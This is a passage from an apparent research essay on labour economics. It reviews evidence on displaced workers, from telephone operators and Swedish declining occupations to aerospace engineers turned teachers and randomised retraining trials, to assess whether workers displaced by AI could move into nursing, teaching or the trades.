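| Other office clerk | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
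| Teaching, nursing, factory or domestic work | No significant growth | | |

The main pattern is clear, though several of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Women in their early twenties often became secretaries, who were paid about as much as operators, while teenagers more often waited tables, which paid less. On average, the youngest group's occupations paid about 2 percent less than before.

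Teaching and nursing were common occupations for women at the time, and neither grew significantly. This is the only direct test of these destinations in the studies described here, and it is evidence against the absorption claim. However, many school boards refused to employ married women, and nursing required long training, so the comparison with today is rough. The trades were hardly an option for women. Dial exchanges needed maintenance technicians, but AT&T gave nearly all of those jobs to men.

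The evidence that young women's employment held up is also imprecise. The estimated change is close to zero, but the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way, and the lost operator jobs amounted to work for only 0.66 percent of young women. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the employment figures alone therefore can't rule out that none of the lost jobs were replaced by other work. The growth in secretarial and restaurant work makes this unlikely. Wages in those occupations did not clearly fall, though the data are consistent with a rise or fall of up to 10 percent.

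Feigenbaum and Gross think the new jobs appeared because employers found new uses for young women who would otherwise have gone to the telephone company. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in local industries that had never employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Cheaper telephone service can't explain the new jobs. Telephone companies often raised their rates after switching to dialling, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone.

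The operators' successors found work mainly where other employers were already growing. Adjustment was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing, where most jobs went to men and there was probably less demand for women in offices. It was also weaker in cities where the Great Depression hit hardest. There, young women's employment fell after a switch, and it fell further where the slump was deeper. A firm that is losing customers has little reason to look for new uses for spare workers.

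### Occupational decline in Sweden

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) covers many occupations. Its main sample is 877,324 Swedes who were working and aged 25 to 36 in 1985. Government records gave their earnings for every year from 1986 to 2013.

"Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline", a study of Swedish workers, identifies declining occupations by comparing the 1986–87 and 2018–19 editions of the American government's *Occupational Outlook Handbook*. It counts an occupation as declining if its American employment fell by more than a quarter. These occupations included typists, office telephone operators, machine fitters and seamstresses, and about 13 percent of Swedish employees worked in them in 1985. The study uses American figures because Swedish ones could also reflect workers' own choices. If Swedish typists had left for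 better jobs, the number of typists would have fallen even though employers still wanted them.

Workers in declining occupations also had less schooling to begin with, for instance, and might have earned less anyway. Edin and colleagues therefore compared them with other workers of the same sex, age, education, county and 1985 earnings. For men, they could also compare test scores from military service, which were about the same in both groups after accounting for these factors.

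The older handbook also printed a growth forecast for each occupation. The researchers held these forecasts constant, along with each occupation's earlier growth in Sweden, and so came close to isolating decline that nobody had expected. For example, if two occupations were both forecast to grow at an average rate and one later collapsed, a young worker in 1985 had no obvious reason to avoid the one that collapsed.

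Over the 28 years, workers in declining occupations earned 2 to 5 percent less in total than similar workers in other occupations, a loss equal to about one to two years of their initial pay. They were also employed for two to six fewer months, out of an average of about 23 years. The lower figures come from comparing people in similar occupations and industries, and the higher ones from comparing people with similar personal characteristics. Declines that Edin and colleagues could link to technology had much the same effect as other declines.

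The lowest-paid third within each occupation lost much more, 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and 1.2 to 1.4 years of work. By a rough calculation, the other two thirds lost at most about 3 percent on average. The researchers reason that a poor typist would probably also struggle to get hired as a cashier, while a good typist had better options. This would apply within a well-paid profession too, so a junior or weak programmer may be at more risk than programmers' high median wage suggests.

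Retraining accounted for little of the lost working time. Between 1992 and 2013, workers in declining occupations spent on average about six more days in state retraining than similar workers in other occupations, and those in the lowest-paid third spent ten more. These are increases of 21 and 29 percent relative to the average, but they amount to few days because most people did no state retraining. The records cover only programmes run by the public employment service, so a typist who went to university to become a teacher would not appear in them. The lowest-paid third also spent 63 more days registered as unemployed. Unemployment and retraining together account for only 22 percent of their lost working time, and how they spent the rest is unknown.

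Older workers could also retire early. Among people aged 37 to 48 in 1985, about half of the lost working time came from retiring slightly earlier. Those aged 49 to 60 lost less, probably because most of them retired before their occupations had shrunk much.

Edin and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on the average loss, because people in growing occupations probably gained from new technology, which widens the gap between them and workers in declining occupations. Swedish policy may not be the main reason the losses were modest. The state spends heavily on helping people change jobs, but the same researchers found similarly modest, though less precisely estimated, losses in the United States.

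The study measures whether people left their occupation, but does not report where they went. Only 29 percent of the sample were in the same occupation in 2013 as in 1985, and occupational decline lowered that chance by 4.5 to 11 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Some of those who left may well have become care assistants, electricians or teachers, but the results don't show how many.

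### Losses after sudden job loss

The best-known study of layoffs finds much larger losses. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) used quarterly earnings records from Pennsylvania for 1974 to 1986 to follow people who had worked for the same firm for at least six years and left when it cut its workforce by more than 30 percent from its earlier peak. Six years later, these workers were still earning about $6,000 a year less than expected in 1987 dollars, a loss equal to 25 percent of their previous pay. Most of the recovery came in the first three years, with little sign of more after that.

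Workers who left firms making mass cuts had seen their pay start to fall about three years earlier, partly because the firms were laying people off temporarily. Comparing their new pay with their pay in their last year at the firm would therefore have missed nearly half the loss. Workers who left firms that were not making mass cuts recovered within three to five years, but many of them had probably quit by choice.

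The loss depended heavily on which sector people found work in. Manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job earned 18 to 20 percent less than expected, and it hardly mattered whether they stayed in the same narrow industry. Those who left manufacturing earned 38 percent less than expected. Local conditions mattered too. Workers displaced around Pittsburgh, which was in a deep slump, lost about $2,800 more a year than those around Philadelphia.

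Office workers may have been better off than these averages suggest. Five years after leaving, people displaced from finance and services earned about $2,500 a year less than expected, compared with $11,200 for workers from steel and other primary metals. But Jacobson and colleagues recorded industries rather than occupations, so a bank's cleaner and its accountant count in the same group. The study also can't identify moves into care, the trades or teaching, because a hospital job could be nursing or bookkeeping.

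The 25 percent figure also leaves out the people who did worst, because the sample included only workers with some earnings in every calendar year. About a fifth of long-serving workers who left their firms never had earnings in Pennsylvania again. Some had moved or started a business, but others had presumably stopped working.

*Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (Huckfeldt, 2021) compares displaced workers who stayed in their occupation with those who changed it. It uses a national survey of displaced workers from 1984 to 2018, limited to the 24,920 people who had gone from one full-time job to another. Outside recessions, those who stayed in their occupation earned about 4 percent less a week in the new job, and those who changed earned about 10 percent less. In a second survey, which followed people for longer, those who stayed recovered within four years, while those who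 changed were still well behind after ten.

White male graduates, the reference group in Huckfeldt's estimates, had about a 27 percent chance of moving to a lower-paid occupation after losing a job and about a 25 percent chance of moving to a better-paid one. Those who moved down account for almost all of the extra loss. Losing a job in a recession made a downward move about 3 percentage points more likely and an upward move no more likely. Huckfeldt ranked the new occupations by average pay and did not separate out care, the trades or teaching, so a clerk who became a nurse would count as moving up and one who became a home health aide as moving down.

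Technology seems to cause many of the downward moves. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) used the skills listed in online job advertisements to estimate how fast each occupation was changing. They attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. A draughtsman who loses his job, for example, may find that new drafting jobs require software he has never used, so he takes a lower-paid job that still uses his old skills. In a summary of the research, they add that the result comes mainly from workers leaving the most exposed occupations.

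Of the layoff studies, this is the closest to what AI might do, and it suggests that displaced workers tend to move to jobs similar to their old ones. A displaced developer would be more likely to take a help desk job than to go to nursing school. But the 45 percent refers to lower-paid occupations in general and does not separate out the loss from moves into care, the trades or teaching.

*Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) covers workers who lost their jobs in the Great Recession. Most of their lost earnings came from lower hourly wages rather than shorter hours. Only 11 percent came from losing an employer that paid everyone well. The rest suggests that their skills were worth less elsewhere or that their old jobs had suited them unusually well.

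### Why the losses differ so much

The estimates of a 25 percent earnings loss and a 2 to 5 percent loss are compatible because the studies average over different people. Everyone in the Pennsylvania sample had left a firm that was shedding workers, while the Swedish sample includes everyone who started out in a declining occupation, many of whom never lost a job. If between 8 and 20 percent of the Swedes had lost 25 percent of their earnings and the rest had lost nothing, the average loss would have been 2 to 5 percent.

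Slow decline also lets employers shrink an occupation without many layoffs. Relative to other occupations, the declining ones in Sweden shrank by at most about a third over 28 years, or about 1.4 percent a year. Roughly 2 percent of workers retire each year, so employers could have achieved much of the reduction by not replacing retirees. The telephone company could rely even more on departures, since up to 40 percent of its operators left every year.

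The findings on age are harder to reconcile. Telephone operators over 25 did worst, but the published version of the Pennsylvania study, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), reports that losses depended only slightly on age. Differences between the samples may explain this. Older operators' losses came largely from stopping work, and the Pennsylvania study excludes anyone who went a full year without earnings. It also includes few workers over 50, so it provides little evidence about a 58-year-old accountant who decides to retire.

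Jacobson and colleagues find larger losses among people who moved further from their old work, as does Huckfeldt, and Braxton and Taska's results suggest the same. Part of the difference must be selection, since people usually leave a field because they can't find good work in it. A steelworker who took a job in a shop might have done even worse by waiting for the mill to reopen. The 38 percent loss among those who left manufacturing therefore doesn't prove that leaving was a mistake, and it would be wrong to apply that figure to a clerk who chooses to train as a nurse.

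### Graduates facing a faster shock

The gap between incumbents and entrants seems likely to carry over to AI. A student can choose nursing instead of accountancy at little extra cost, while a 45-year-old accountant has already paid to train in accountancy. Telephone operators were also relatively well placed to change occupation, because they were young, had usually left school at about 18, and had not needed years to learn the job. Edin and colleagues warn that professionals could lose more than the workers in their study, because professionals have invested more in skills that are useful mainly in their own occupation. Some also earn more than they could in any other job that needs the same ability.

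The small average loss in Sweden applies to AI only if AI spreads slowly. In Levy Yeyati's model, employers at the peak of the slower transition eliminate about 7.5 percent of the affected jobs in a single year, roughly five times the Swedish rate. In the faster transition they eliminate 25 percent. Retirement and normal turnover could not absorb cuts of that size, which would leave many more people in the position of the Pennsylvania workers. A 25 percent loss of earnings would cost the median software developer about $34,000 a year.

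Automation also eliminated only one occupation in each city, and operators made up about 2 percent of working women, similar to the share of today's workforce in customer service. Office work was expanding quickly, so other employers could hire the next generation. About a third of the jobs that replaced operating were secretarial. If AI shrinks many office occupations at once, as Kinder warns, displaced graduates will lack the related jobs that helped earlier workers.

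In every period, workers fared worse where or when the economy was weak. Young women failed to find other work where the Depression was worst, Swedish losses grew in the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s, and Pennsylvanians lost more around Pittsburgh. A government that kept overall demand strong would therefore probably reduce the losses from AI, even if it did nothing about training. But Jacobson and colleagues estimate that a labour market as strong as Philadelphia's would have cut the Pennsylvanians' long-term loss by only 30 percent.

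## Earlier slumps and the movement of professionals into other work

Most of the people in those records were operators, typists and factory workers. The aerospace engineers who lost their jobs when the Cold War ended are a closer match for today's software developers. They had degrees and good salaries, and many had spent years learning to design weapons that the Pentagon no longer wanted. Many also lived in southern California, where schools were short of mathematics and science teachers. The federal government paid for a few of the engineers to retrain.

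### Aerospace workers in California

California had 376,200 aerospace jobs in 1988 and had lost more than 130,000 of them by February 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace Layoffs Lead to Chronic Joblessness*. That is about 7 percent of the original jobs a year. Sweden's declining occupations shrank at about a fifth of that pace, and Levy Yeyati's slower AI transition reaches a similar rate only at its peak.

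Paul Ong and Janette Lawrence of the University of California, Los Angeles, used unemployment-insurance records to follow two groups of these workers. Half of those who lost their jobs in 1989 were jobless two years later or had left the state. About a third had found new jobs but earned 33 percent less than before, often in retail and other service jobs without health insurance. In Los Angeles County, only 17 percent were back in aerospace at close to their old wages.

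The second group lost their jobs between April 1991 and June 1992, and a third of them were jobless for more than seven months. Engineers did worse than most, with 41 percent out of work for 27 weeks or more, almost the same share as among workers over 55.

The results for the 1989 group probably overstate the engineers' losses. The 33 percent fall in earnings covers all aerospace workers, including machinists and clerks, and Californian records don't show whether an engineer took a good job in Seattle or gave up looking. *After the Cold War* (1992), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, describes 70 engineers whom the aircraft maker Grumman laid off on Long Island in 1989. Almost all stayed in engineering, but 53 percent had to leave New York State to do so.

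Company records show much better outcomes, but they leave out everyone who was still looking for work. Among engineers who lost defence jobs at McDonnell Douglas in St Louis in 1990 and 1991 and found new ones, 57 percent earned the same as before, 20 percent earned more and 23 percent earned less. Lockheed's job centre in Burbank, where about half the clients were engineers, recorded 299 placements by May 1991. Just over half were with other defence or aerospace firms, and the rest were in fields such as computer services, entertainment, insurance and health. The slump in California continued after that date.

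Part of the problem was that Californian electronics firms avoided hiring defence engineers whose skills they could have used, as Thomas and Ong (2002) found in *Barriers to Rehiring of Displaced Workers*. Employers complained that the engineers had picked up habits in aerospace that did not suit electronics. Defence projects usually ran for years, put performance ahead of cost, and required a lot of paperwork for a single customer. Thomas and Ong conclude that people can carry unhelpful habits from one industry to another even when their technical skills are useful in both. Employers might well have the same doubts about a fifty-year-old lawyer who applies for a plumbing apprenticeship.

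However, aerospace workers as a whole did not fare unusually badly. RAND's *Life After Cutbacks* and *Special government assistance to defense-dependent industry workers* both tested the common assumption that they had suffered more than workers in comparable industries. The second found that their experiences were not appreciably different from those of other Californians who had made durable goods. This does not contradict Thomas and Ong, since engineers were only part of the aerospace workforce, but it suggests that most of the damage came from losing a job in a bad economy rather than from having worked in defence. Schoeni and Dardia, in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers in the 1990s*, followed 833,004 Californian workers from 1989 to 1994 and found patterns of earnings loss similar to those in other places and periods.

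### Where New England's defence workers went

These Californian results don't show how many people went into care, the trades or teaching. A better record of new occupations comes from New England, where the defence cuts coincided with the region's worst recession since the 1930s. Yolanda Kodrzycki, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, studied about 5,000 people who had lost jobs at defence firms and military bases and sought help at government centres. She had both the old and new occupations for 1,237 of those who found work in Massachusetts. The pay figures in the table also include people from Maine and Vermont.

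| Type of job | Share before layoff | Share after | Median share of old hourly pay earned in the new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, technical and managerial | 37.4% | 36.5% | 91% |
| Clerical and sales | 12.4% | 16.9% | 71% |
| Services | 2.2% | 4.0% | 62% |
| Production | 48.0% | 42.5% | 82% |

By a rough calculation from Kodrzycki's figures, about three quarters of the professionals who found jobs went back into professional, technical or managerial work, where they averaged 96 percent of their old pay. Professionals and production workers who took service jobs averaged only 62 percent. Service jobs in American statistics include care assistance, cleaning and waiting tables. The share of the group in service jobs nearly doubled, but that was only about 22 more people out of 1,237.

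There was no general move into the trades either. Production jobs, which in this study include electricians, welders and mechanics, became less common. Teachers and registered nurses normally count as professionals, so the table might not show engineers who retrained for those jobs. The centres did send people on courses in nursing and in heating and air-conditioning maintenance, along with many conventional courses in databases and spreadsheets.

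Finding any job took a long time. After 18 months, 46 percent of the professional, technical and managerial workers had found one while using the centres, compared with 31 percent of all workers aged 55 or over. Some of the others may have found work on their own. People who searched for longer did not generally get better jobs, and each extra year of searching was associated with a further loss of about 3.5 percent of the old wage.

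Staff at the centres had doubts about retraining. Preparing defence workers for jobs that paid as well as their old ones would have cost far more per person than the centres had to spend. Staff also asked "retraining for what?", because they could not be sure that attractive fields such as health care and law would keep hiring.

### Retraining engineers in the 1970s

American engineers had been through a worse slump twenty years earlier. Between 1970 and 1973, cuts in defence and other industries reduced the number of engineering jobs by 13 percent. Between 75,000 and 100,000 engineers, scientists and technicians were unemployed when the federal government started its main programme to help them. The government spent about $28 million over two years on job searches, moving costs and training for specific jobs, and 34,000 participants are known to have found work, according to the Office of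 Technology Assessment.

Two small schemes helped people move into new fields. In one, unemployed engineers surveyed employers in 14 cities for a society of professional engineers and identified some 55,000 possible jobs. The society then retrained 329 people for industries that were hiring, such as food production, health care and pollution control, and 302 of them soon found work. In the other, 376 people took a 30-day course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or the University of California, Berkeley, to prepare for jobs in local government. About eight in ten had a job within seven months, though not all in government, and most took a pay cut.

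These placement rates are impressive given that the average age in the first scheme was 45. But the two schemes together trained only 705 people, fewer than 1 percent of those out of work, and the second accepted only one applicant in nineteen. Most of the training also let engineers keep using what they knew. They could move from designing missiles to designing sewage plants, for example, without starting again as apprentices.

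In the 1990s, Boeing retrained 176 engineers at its Wichita plant, many of them from military work, to design the structures of commercial airliners. They spent 12 weeks in classes and on the factory floor at full pay, and all but eight finished. A company retraining programme at an aerospace plant in southern California ended after more than 60 percent of the class dropped out. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that group retraining worked when companies chose candidates carefully and the jobs at the end required engineering rather than technician or blue-collar skills. Two programmes are weak evidence for a general rule, but the conclusion is discouraging for plans to retrain software developers as electricians.

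### How many engineers became teachers

Teaching should have suited displaced engineers better than most alternatives. They knew mathematics, schools wanted them, and an engineer with an early pension could live on a teacher's salary. By one estimate from 1988, about 26 programmes across the country trained engineers and scientists to become teachers.

The schemes with published numbers were tiny. In 1990, the aerospace company Rockwell and the state of California enrolled 17 Rockwell retirees in a nine-month course. A Texas Christian University scheme for retired and laid-off people and others with degrees in mathematics or science trained 20 people in its first two years, and 19 of them were teaching in Fort Worth in January 1991. That rate is excellent, but some of the trainees had not lost a job.

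Federal regulations limited publicly funded retraining to displaced workers who needed it, and many local agencies took this to exclude graduates. One agency refused to pay for a laid-off defence mathematician to train as a mathematics teacher because she already had "a marketable degree". A displaced accountant would face the same objection if an agency applied that reasoning today.

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, ran a much better-funded scheme in Los Angeles from 1995. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the Defense Department offered $5 million over five years and that the council hoped to train 60 scientists and engineers as teachers in two years. An approving Los Angeles Times editorial, *A Retraining Program That Adds Up*, said officials expected no one to have trouble finding a teaching job.

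About 250 people or groups received application forms and 63 applied. The council offered places to 20 and named four reserves, and 15 people started. Twelve completed the one-year course, and nine were still teaching in December 1998, two of them part-time in adult schools. The project cost $1,778,000, or about $198,000 for each person still teaching. Much of the money went on starting the scheme and supporting the trainees, so a larger programme would have cost less per teacher.

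The trainees' average age was 48, and all had worked in aerospace. According to the National Research Council's *DRI Fellows*, a chapter of its final report, they each received $22,000 to live on during the course and paid no university fees. Their average starting salary as teachers was $30,343. The median salary for aerospace engineers with about twenty years' experience was $51,650 in 1989, so teaching would have meant a pay cut of roughly 41 percent, even before adjusting for inflation. But most of the trainees had been unemployed or in low-paid jobs, and teaching probably left them better off financially than either.

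The scheme's biggest obstacle was California's requirement that most trainees pass a test in the subject they planned to teach. Everyone failed at the first attempt, even though they had used mathematics for a living and had tutors. The mathematics test was unusually hard, with an overall pass rate of only 15.1 percent, so their failure is little evidence about engineers in particular. But it shows how a licensing rule can block even well-supported career changers. By the end of 1998, only five of the nine still teaching had passed.

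Trainees also left for more personal reasons. One disliked managing a classroom, and another left for financial reasons. The programme dismissed a third because supervising teachers gave him poor reviews. Several of those who stayed turned down offers to return to aerospace.

The largest programme of this kind was for soldiers. Congress created Troops to Teachers in 1992, when it was shrinking the armed forces. *Troops to Teachers* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviews the programme's first seven years. The programme accepted 13,756 people, and schools hired 3,821 of them, or 28 percent. The 3,821 figure undercounts the teachers the programme helped, because many veterans used its advice without applying. Texas counted 1,273 new teachers where the federal records showed 571. Of those who received federal money, 71 percent were still teaching after five years, compared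 with about 50 percent of teachers nationally, though people who took a stipend had promised to teach for five years.

Applications fell from 5,250 in 1995 to 2,197 in 1996, after the stipends of up to $5,000 ended. By 2000 they were down to 1,110. Low unemployment and high pay for technical workers may also have put people off, according to GAO, and the armed forces were no longer shrinking.

The documented schemes for engineers produced dozens of teachers, in years when California alone lost more than 130,000 aerospace jobs. Other engineers surely became teachers through ordinary courses and went uncounted. Still, there is no sign that more than a small fraction took up teaching, even though they had the right degrees, local schools were short of teachers and at least some public money was available.

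### Offshoring, newsrooms and office software

Professionals in other industries also tended to stay close to their old work or move to lower-paid jobs. In the late 1990s, American companies began buying more services, such as programming and accounting, from India and China. Runjuan Liu and Daniel Trefler, in *A Sorted Tale of Globalization* (2011), compared the same Americans' jobs in consecutive years between 1996 and 2007. They estimate that ten years of rising service imports increased moves into lower-paying occupations by 17 percent and moves into higher-paying ones by 4 percent. Workers exposed to these imports also became somewhat more likely to lose their jobs, while the earnings of those who stayed in their occupation fell by about 2 percent.

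These results, like Huckfeldt's, rank occupations only by average pay, so they don't show how many people became teachers. The overall effect was small because offshoring affected a limited share of office work. For AI, the balance between moves into lower-paid and higher-paid occupations is more informative than the totals.

In 2012, Australian newspapers made more than a thousand journalists redundant. New Beats, a university research project, surveyed many of those who had left. Former reporters commonly combined freelance journalism with other work, or moved into corporate communications and university teaching, often for less money. These jobs let them keep using their writing and interviewing skills. Teaching journalism to undergraduates is very different from teaching in a primary school, which would have required a new qualification. People who answer such surveys may be more attached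 to journalism than those who don't, so the surveys could miss some who became electricians.

Office software is the closest precedent for AI in clerical work. Marcus Dillender and Eliza Forsythe, in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (2022), used online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016 to see when employers began asking office-support staff to use new programs. These employers also demanded more skills and gave the staff some tasks that more senior office workers had done. Where the software spread faster, office-support jobs became scarcer, but graduates who held them earned more and total employment rose.

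This fits Autor and Thompson's argument that automating the simple part of a job can make the rest more specialised. It is good for local economies and for secretaries with degrees. But Dillender and Forsythe also found that wages fell for other workers, including those who had never been to college. Their data describe places rather than individuals, so clerks who lost their jobs may not have been among those who gained.

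### Who starts teaching in a recession

Schools seem to benefit when other graduate jobs disappear. In *Weak Markets, Strong Teachers*, Nagler, Piopiunik and West (2020) compared teachers who had started during recessions with those who had started in better times, using a sample of 33,000 in Florida's public schools. The recession starters were significantly more effective, as measured by value added, a statistical estimate of how much a teacher raises pupils' test scores beyond what one would expect.

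The explanation comes from a simple model of how people choose occupations. Suppose a talented graduate could earn $60,000 in business or $45,000 as a teacher. She chooses business unless she particularly wants to teach. If a recession cuts her business offer to $40,000 while teaching salaries stay the same, teaching pays more. A weaker graduate, whose business offer was never above $45,000, might have taught in either year. Schools therefore have more good candidates in a recession, even if they hire no more people than usual.

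Many of the recession recruits also stayed in teaching after the economy recovered, according to a summary by the Fordham Institute, an education think tank. If AI permanently reduced graduates' pay in office jobs, schools might get this benefit every year.

But the study measures how good new teachers are, not how many professionals change career. New teachers are often recent graduates with no previous profession, as many of those in Texas probably were. A recession could therefore improve a school's applicants a good deal even if none of them were displaced mid-career professionals.

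Students who have yet to choose a degree respond differently. In *Investment over the Business Cycle* (2021), Erica Blom, Brian Cadena and Benjamin Keys compared Americans who reached college age at times of high and low unemployment. Those who faced high unemployment were more likely to choose degrees that led to better pay and more reliable work, such as engineering, accounting and nursing, and less likely to choose early and elementary education. A recession can therefore lead more graduates in other subjects to apply for teaching jobs while fewer new students choose to train as teachers.

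For nursing, this is encouraging evidence that young people will go where the jobs are. It is less reassuring that students also chose accounting. They relied on what had been secure in earlier recessions, and some of those fields may not be secure against AI.

### Nurses who return to work

The number of working nurses rose quickly during the recession that began in December 2007. In *The Recent Surge in Nurse Employment* (2009), Peter Buerhaus, David Auerbach and Douglas Staiger estimated that American hospitals added the equivalent of about 243,000 full-time registered nurses in 2007 and 2008. This increase might seem to show that many people who had lost other jobs moved into care.

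Someone who lost a bank job in the autumn of 2008 could not have trained as a registered nurse by December, so most of the sudden increase in working nurses had to come from people who already had a licence. Some nurses came back to work or took more shifts because their spouses had lost jobs or feared losing them, and others put off retirement.

In a later article in the New England Journal of Medicine, the same researchers warned that this extra supply could be temporary. They projected that as the job market recovered, the equivalent of about 118,000 full-time nurses would leave by 2015.

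Nurses who return to work can make it harder for career changers to find nursing jobs. Many newly qualified nurses struggled to find hospital jobs after the 2008 recession because experienced nurses had filled the vacancies. An accountant who began an accelerated nursing degree in 2008 would have graduated into that market.

AI could prompt the same response. If a software developer loses his job and his wife is a nurse who works three days a week, the quickest way for the couple to recover some income may be for her to work five. Hospitals would have fewer vacancies, and the household would be better off than if she had kept her old hours. But he would still be unemployed, and there would be fewer openings for anyone who retrained.

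### When the old jobs do not come back

An unemployed engineer in an ordinary recession has a good reason to wait, because demand usually recovers and two years of retraining may be wasted if his old employer rehires him in six months. If AI has permanently replaced his work, waiting is a mistake. More professionals might therefore retrain after automation than after past recessions, and fewer would return to their old occupation. Low rates of movement in earlier slumps could underestimate how many would eventually go into nursing or teaching.

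The aerospace case partly tests this, because many of the defence jobs never returned and California's aerospace industry is still far smaller than it was in 1988. Yet few engineers are known to have become teachers. The most likely reason is that they could still find work elsewhere as engineers or in computing, particularly once the technology boom of the late 1990s began. If AI shrank many kinds of office work at once, as Kinder warns, displaced developers would have fewer such alternatives, so more of them might move than the engineers did.

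Recessions also cut school budgets, so schools often have the best applicants when they can least afford to hire. American public schools lost roughly 300,000 jobs between 2008 and 2012. Automation need not cut school budgets unless it coincides with a slump or governments fail to tax the gains.

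## Trials and evaluations of retraining

Twelve of the 15 people who started the Los Angeles teaching course finished it, but nobody knows how many would have become teachers without it. To measure a course's effect, researchers need to know what happened to similar people who didn't take it. The most reliable way is to choose the students at random, so that they differ only by chance from the people who missed out.

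### Nursing degrees by lottery

A large community college in California once had more qualified applicants than places for its associate degree in nursing, so it held a lottery. In *The Returns to a Large Community College Program*, the economist Michel Grosz (2020) used the lottery results to estimate that enrolling raised earnings by 44 percent about five years after the application and made people about 19 percentage points more likely to work in health care.

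This is the best evidence that retraining for one of the destination occupations can raise earnings, but the size of the gain is uncertain. With only 1,730 applicants, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 8 to 93 percent. In a 2019 online appendix, Grosz also estimates the gain at about $1,600 a quarter using all the data, and about $3,200 after excluding any individual's quarterly earnings above $30,000. Only the second estimate is statistically significant.

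Over a year, those estimates amount to $6,400 and $13,000, far less than the nearly $53,000 difference between the median pay of nurses and customer service representatives. The $433,000 gain calculated for a 40-year-old administrative assistant may therefore be much too high. If becoming a nurse raised her pay by only $6,000 a year, she would never earn back three years of lost wages.

The true gain is probably somewhere in between. Most people who lost the lottery applied again, which took one click. Winning the first draw made applicants 49 percentage points more likely to start the course immediately but only about 18 points more likely ever to start it. Grosz was therefore often comparing people who became nurses with people who became nurses a little later. *Community Colleges and Careers*, Grosz's follow-up using licensing records, found that enrolling made people 59 points more likely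 to hold an active nursing licence within three years. After seven years the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The study values a licence at $5,000 to $6,000 a year.

Grosz also compared the students with their own earlier earnings. In the first year of the course they earned 41 to 48 percent less than their past pay would have predicted. They caught up after about two years, and from the third year they were roughly 30 to 50 percent ahead. On these figures the degree returned about 31 percent a year, even if the benefits stopped after five years. (The lottery estimates imply 60 percent, but only because they show almost no loss of pay during the course, which is hard to believe.)

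That return is higher than the 22 percent calculated earlier for the assistant and the 14 percent for a software developer, mainly because the applicants had lower earnings to give up. Grosz assumes they would otherwise have earned about $4,740 a quarter. A developer working on a help desk would give up more than three times as much.

The college with the lottery also seems to have been unusual. Grosz made a similar before-and-after comparison for 44,716 nursing students across California. Their earnings rose by an average of 14 percent over the five years after they enrolled, including their time studying, compared with 56 percent at the lottery college. Many of the statewide group graduated into the weak job market around the 2008 recession, so 14 percent may be low for normal times, but 44 percent looks high for a typical programme.

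### Short courses in health care

The federal government has tested shorter health courses on a much larger scale. Its Health Profession Opportunity Grants paid local organisations to train people with low incomes for health care jobs. Abt Associates' *Health Profession Opportunity Grants (HPOG 1.0) Impact Study* (2022) covers 13,802 eligible applicants. Local programmes chose at random which applicants could take part, and the researchers compared those chosen with the rest six years later.

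| Six years later | Could take part | Could not take part |
|---|---|---|
| Had earned any new credential | 78% | 70% |
| Had earned a credential that takes a year or more | 35% | 33% |
| Worked in a health care occupation | 37% | 32% |
| Average earnings per quarter | $6,011 | $6,156 |

The programme moved people into health care, but the differences in earnings and in credentials from long courses are small enough to be due to chance.

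A second round of grants had similar results. Abt Global found that the grants raised employment in health care by four percentage points, but had no detectable effect on earnings after about 15 months. A review of 46 evaluations of similar programmes, cited in the study of the first trial, found that on average the programmes moved people into the target industry without meaningfully raising their earnings.

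These results fit with Grosz's because the two programmes trained people for different jobs. Most courses in the federal programme were short, and many led to work as a nursing assistant, which pays less than the median customer service job. According to OPRE (2021), the research office that commissioned the trial, people who completed short courses went on to earn an average of $23,200 a year, compared with $29,200 for medium-length courses and $47,400 for long ones, such as nursing degrees.

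People who finish long courses may well have earned more anyway, so the courses can't account for the whole difference. Even if they did, the programme would hardly have raised average pay, because it increased the share of people with a long credential by less than three percentage points. Three percent of the $24,200 gap between long and short courses is about $700 a year per person, or $180 a quarter, which random variation could easily hide. *How Do the Impacts of Healthcare Training Vary with Credential Length?*, a study of the same trial, estimates that over the first two years the programme raised earnings by about $2,000 a year more for people who completed long credentials than for those who did not.

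The two groups in the trial also trained about equally, averaging about seven and a half months of college over six years, because people who could not join the programme could usually take similar courses elsewhere. The programme mainly added money and support, such as help with childcare. The trial is therefore good evidence about adding support to short courses, but weaker evidence about whether the courses are worth taking.

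The participants in the federal trial were also less prepared for a degree than Grosz's applicants, who had already passed the science courses that nursing schools require. Those in the trial had earned about $9,300 in the year before they applied, and 45 percent had no education beyond high school. A displaced accountant could probably manage a nursing degree, so Grosz's results are a better guide for her. The federal trial is more relevant to a clerk who needs an income within a month, and it suggests that a short course would get her into care work without making her better off.

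### The national trial of job training

Most publicly funded retraining in the United States isn't specific to health care. Under the Workforce Investment Act, which Congress replaced in 2014 with the similar Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, laid-off and low-income workers could get help at local job centres. In a national trial of this help, the research firm Mathematica randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas to three groups between November 2011 and April 2013. One group received only basic services such as job listings. Another could also get individual help from staff, and the third could apply for training money as well.

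*Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reported that individual help raised earnings over the next 30 months, but that adding access to training money did not raise them further.

Thirty months may be too short to judge a two-year course. Some people without access to the money also paid for training in other ways, which made the groups more alike. Fortson and colleagues add that the results might have differed in a stronger economy or with more funding. But *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) cites evaluations over ten years that also suggest the training did not help.

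The money per person was probably too little to change many careers. Jacobs and Canedy put current spending at about $500 million a year for around 200,000 people, or $2,500 each. Tuition alone for the cheapest accelerated nursing degree is nearly nine times that.

### Displaced factory workers and injured Danes

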